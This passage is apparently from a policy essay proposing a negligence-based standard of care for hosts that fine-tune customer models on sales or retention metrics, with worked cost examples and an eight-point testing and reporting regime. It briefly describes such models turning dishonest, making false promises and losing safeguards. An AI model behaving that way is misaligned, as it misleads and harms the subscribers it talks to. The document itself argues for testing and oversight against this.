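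A small host could run out of money too. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* explains why a negligence rule then works better than strict liability. Suppose a host with $1 million could cause $2 million in losses with precautions or $10 million without them, and the chance of causing a loss is the same either way. Under strict liability, it would lose its $1 million in both cases, so it gains nothing from the precautions. Under negligence, it might keep the money if it took precautions.

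### When ignorance is cheaper

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage companies from testing, because the results may later show that they knew about a danger and expose them to punitive damages. Strict liability wouldn't solve this, so Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to make sure developers investigate risks. A standard that requires testing would help, because skipping the test would itself count as carelessness.

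Suppose one sales model in ten is dishonest and would cause $100,000 in losses, and the $700 test catches every such model. A host that tests also loses an average of $2,000 per model in business, because it turns away one customer in ten, each worth $20,000. Testing therefore costs it $2,700 per model. If the host is liable only for dangers it knows about, it saves that money by not testing. If skipping the test makes it liable for 30% of the losses, not testing costs it an average of $3,000 per model, so testing is cheaper. If its share were below 27%, it would still do better not to test, unless a regulator could fine it.

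The provider should have to prove that it met the standard, because it has the records. A subscriber with a transcript of a false promise should not have to prove what happened inside the provider's systems. Similarly, Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions. Hacker and Holweg would go further, with a new law that presumes a defect or fault if a provider hasn't deposited its original model in a reference archive. The provider could rebut this presumption with evidence that the original model doesn't produce the harmful output.

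A host should also be unable to claim ignorance once it has received complaints. Hacker and Holweg describe a 2013 German judgment requiring Google to act once it learned that its autocomplete was suggesting defamatory search terms. Under the same principle, a host would have to investigate after several subscribers reported the same false promise.

### Open weights and hosts with fewer checks

Holding an open-weight developer to the same standard as a host would be unfair, because the developer never sees the customer's grader or the finished chatbot. But the developer can test before release what sales training does to the model, and exempting it completely would reward the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan notes that victims often struggle to show which open-weight model caused a harm, while a hosted service can keep logs.

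Stanford HAI advised policymakers to focus more on downstream use, information sharing and risk reduction than on whether a model is open or closed, because fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. This advice makes sense for the loss of safeguards, which occurs in both kinds of model. But the difference still matters for liability, because a company that hosts the fine-tuning could have tested the resulting model.

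If the provider and host are separate companies, the host should bear the duties that apply during training. Hosts might then give up control to avoid those duties, for example by letting customers compute every reward on their own machines. But a host that runs the finished model can always test it, so the standard should require that test however the customer trained the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung also warn that a developer could avoid regulation by moving its fine-tuning to a subsidiary, so the rule should cover related companies.

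Customers might still avoid the checks by choosing a host in a country without such rules or by downloading the weights. They would then lose the only other company that might help pay damages. That won't deter a business with few assets, so regulators would have to deal with it directly. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung suggest registration and proof of safety for some customers that significantly weaken a model's safeguards, but they are mainly concerned with far more dangerous misuse. The voluntary guidance they also recommend is more proportionate for a mattress shop.

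### A proposed standard of care

The standard below is a proposal based on the arguments above, not a summary of existing law. It would apply to any host whose customer uses a conversion metric to train a model, or to choose between versions of it, if the model will talk to the public. The host would have to:

1. Ask what the customer rewards, how it will choose between versions and who will use the model, and record the answers.
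2. Warn the customer that this kind of training can make a model less honest and weaken its safeguards.
3. Before training, check whether the grader prefers false replies to true ones, using facts about the customer's products.
4. Penalise misleading replies by default if it controls the reward, and require a written reason from any customer that opts out.
5. Compare the finished model with the original in sales conversations and on dangerous requests. If the target is retention, include users who have a good reason to leave.
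6. Publish its pass marks and block models that fail.
7. Keep the original model, the test results and a record of the grader until the deadline for legal claims has passed.
8. Give end users a way to report false or harmful replies, investigate repeated reports, and suspend a model that keeps misleading people.

An open-weight developer would have to test the effects of sales training before release, publish the results and recommend safeguards.

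The honesty test could start with about 280 answers from each model, to catch large increases in misleading replies, and use about 2,300 for a chatbot with a large audience. A regulator could publish a shared test so that small hosts wouldn't each have to design one. Lawfare notes that courts already treat a company's failure to follow safety standards and industry practice as strong evidence of negligence, so a widely accepted standard could influence cases even before legislators adopt it.

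The standard would also give hosts considerable power over their customers. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators already require large firms to reserve the right to inspect other companies and to act on violations, and warns that a badly designed system gives those firms authority without accountability. A host that blocks or suspends a model should therefore give its reasons and let the customer challenge them, but it shouldn't have to keep a dangerous model running during the challenge.

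Finally, the law would have to stop hosts from using indemnities or liability caps to shift their share of liability to the customer. Otherwise, hosts would have much less reason to follow the standard.
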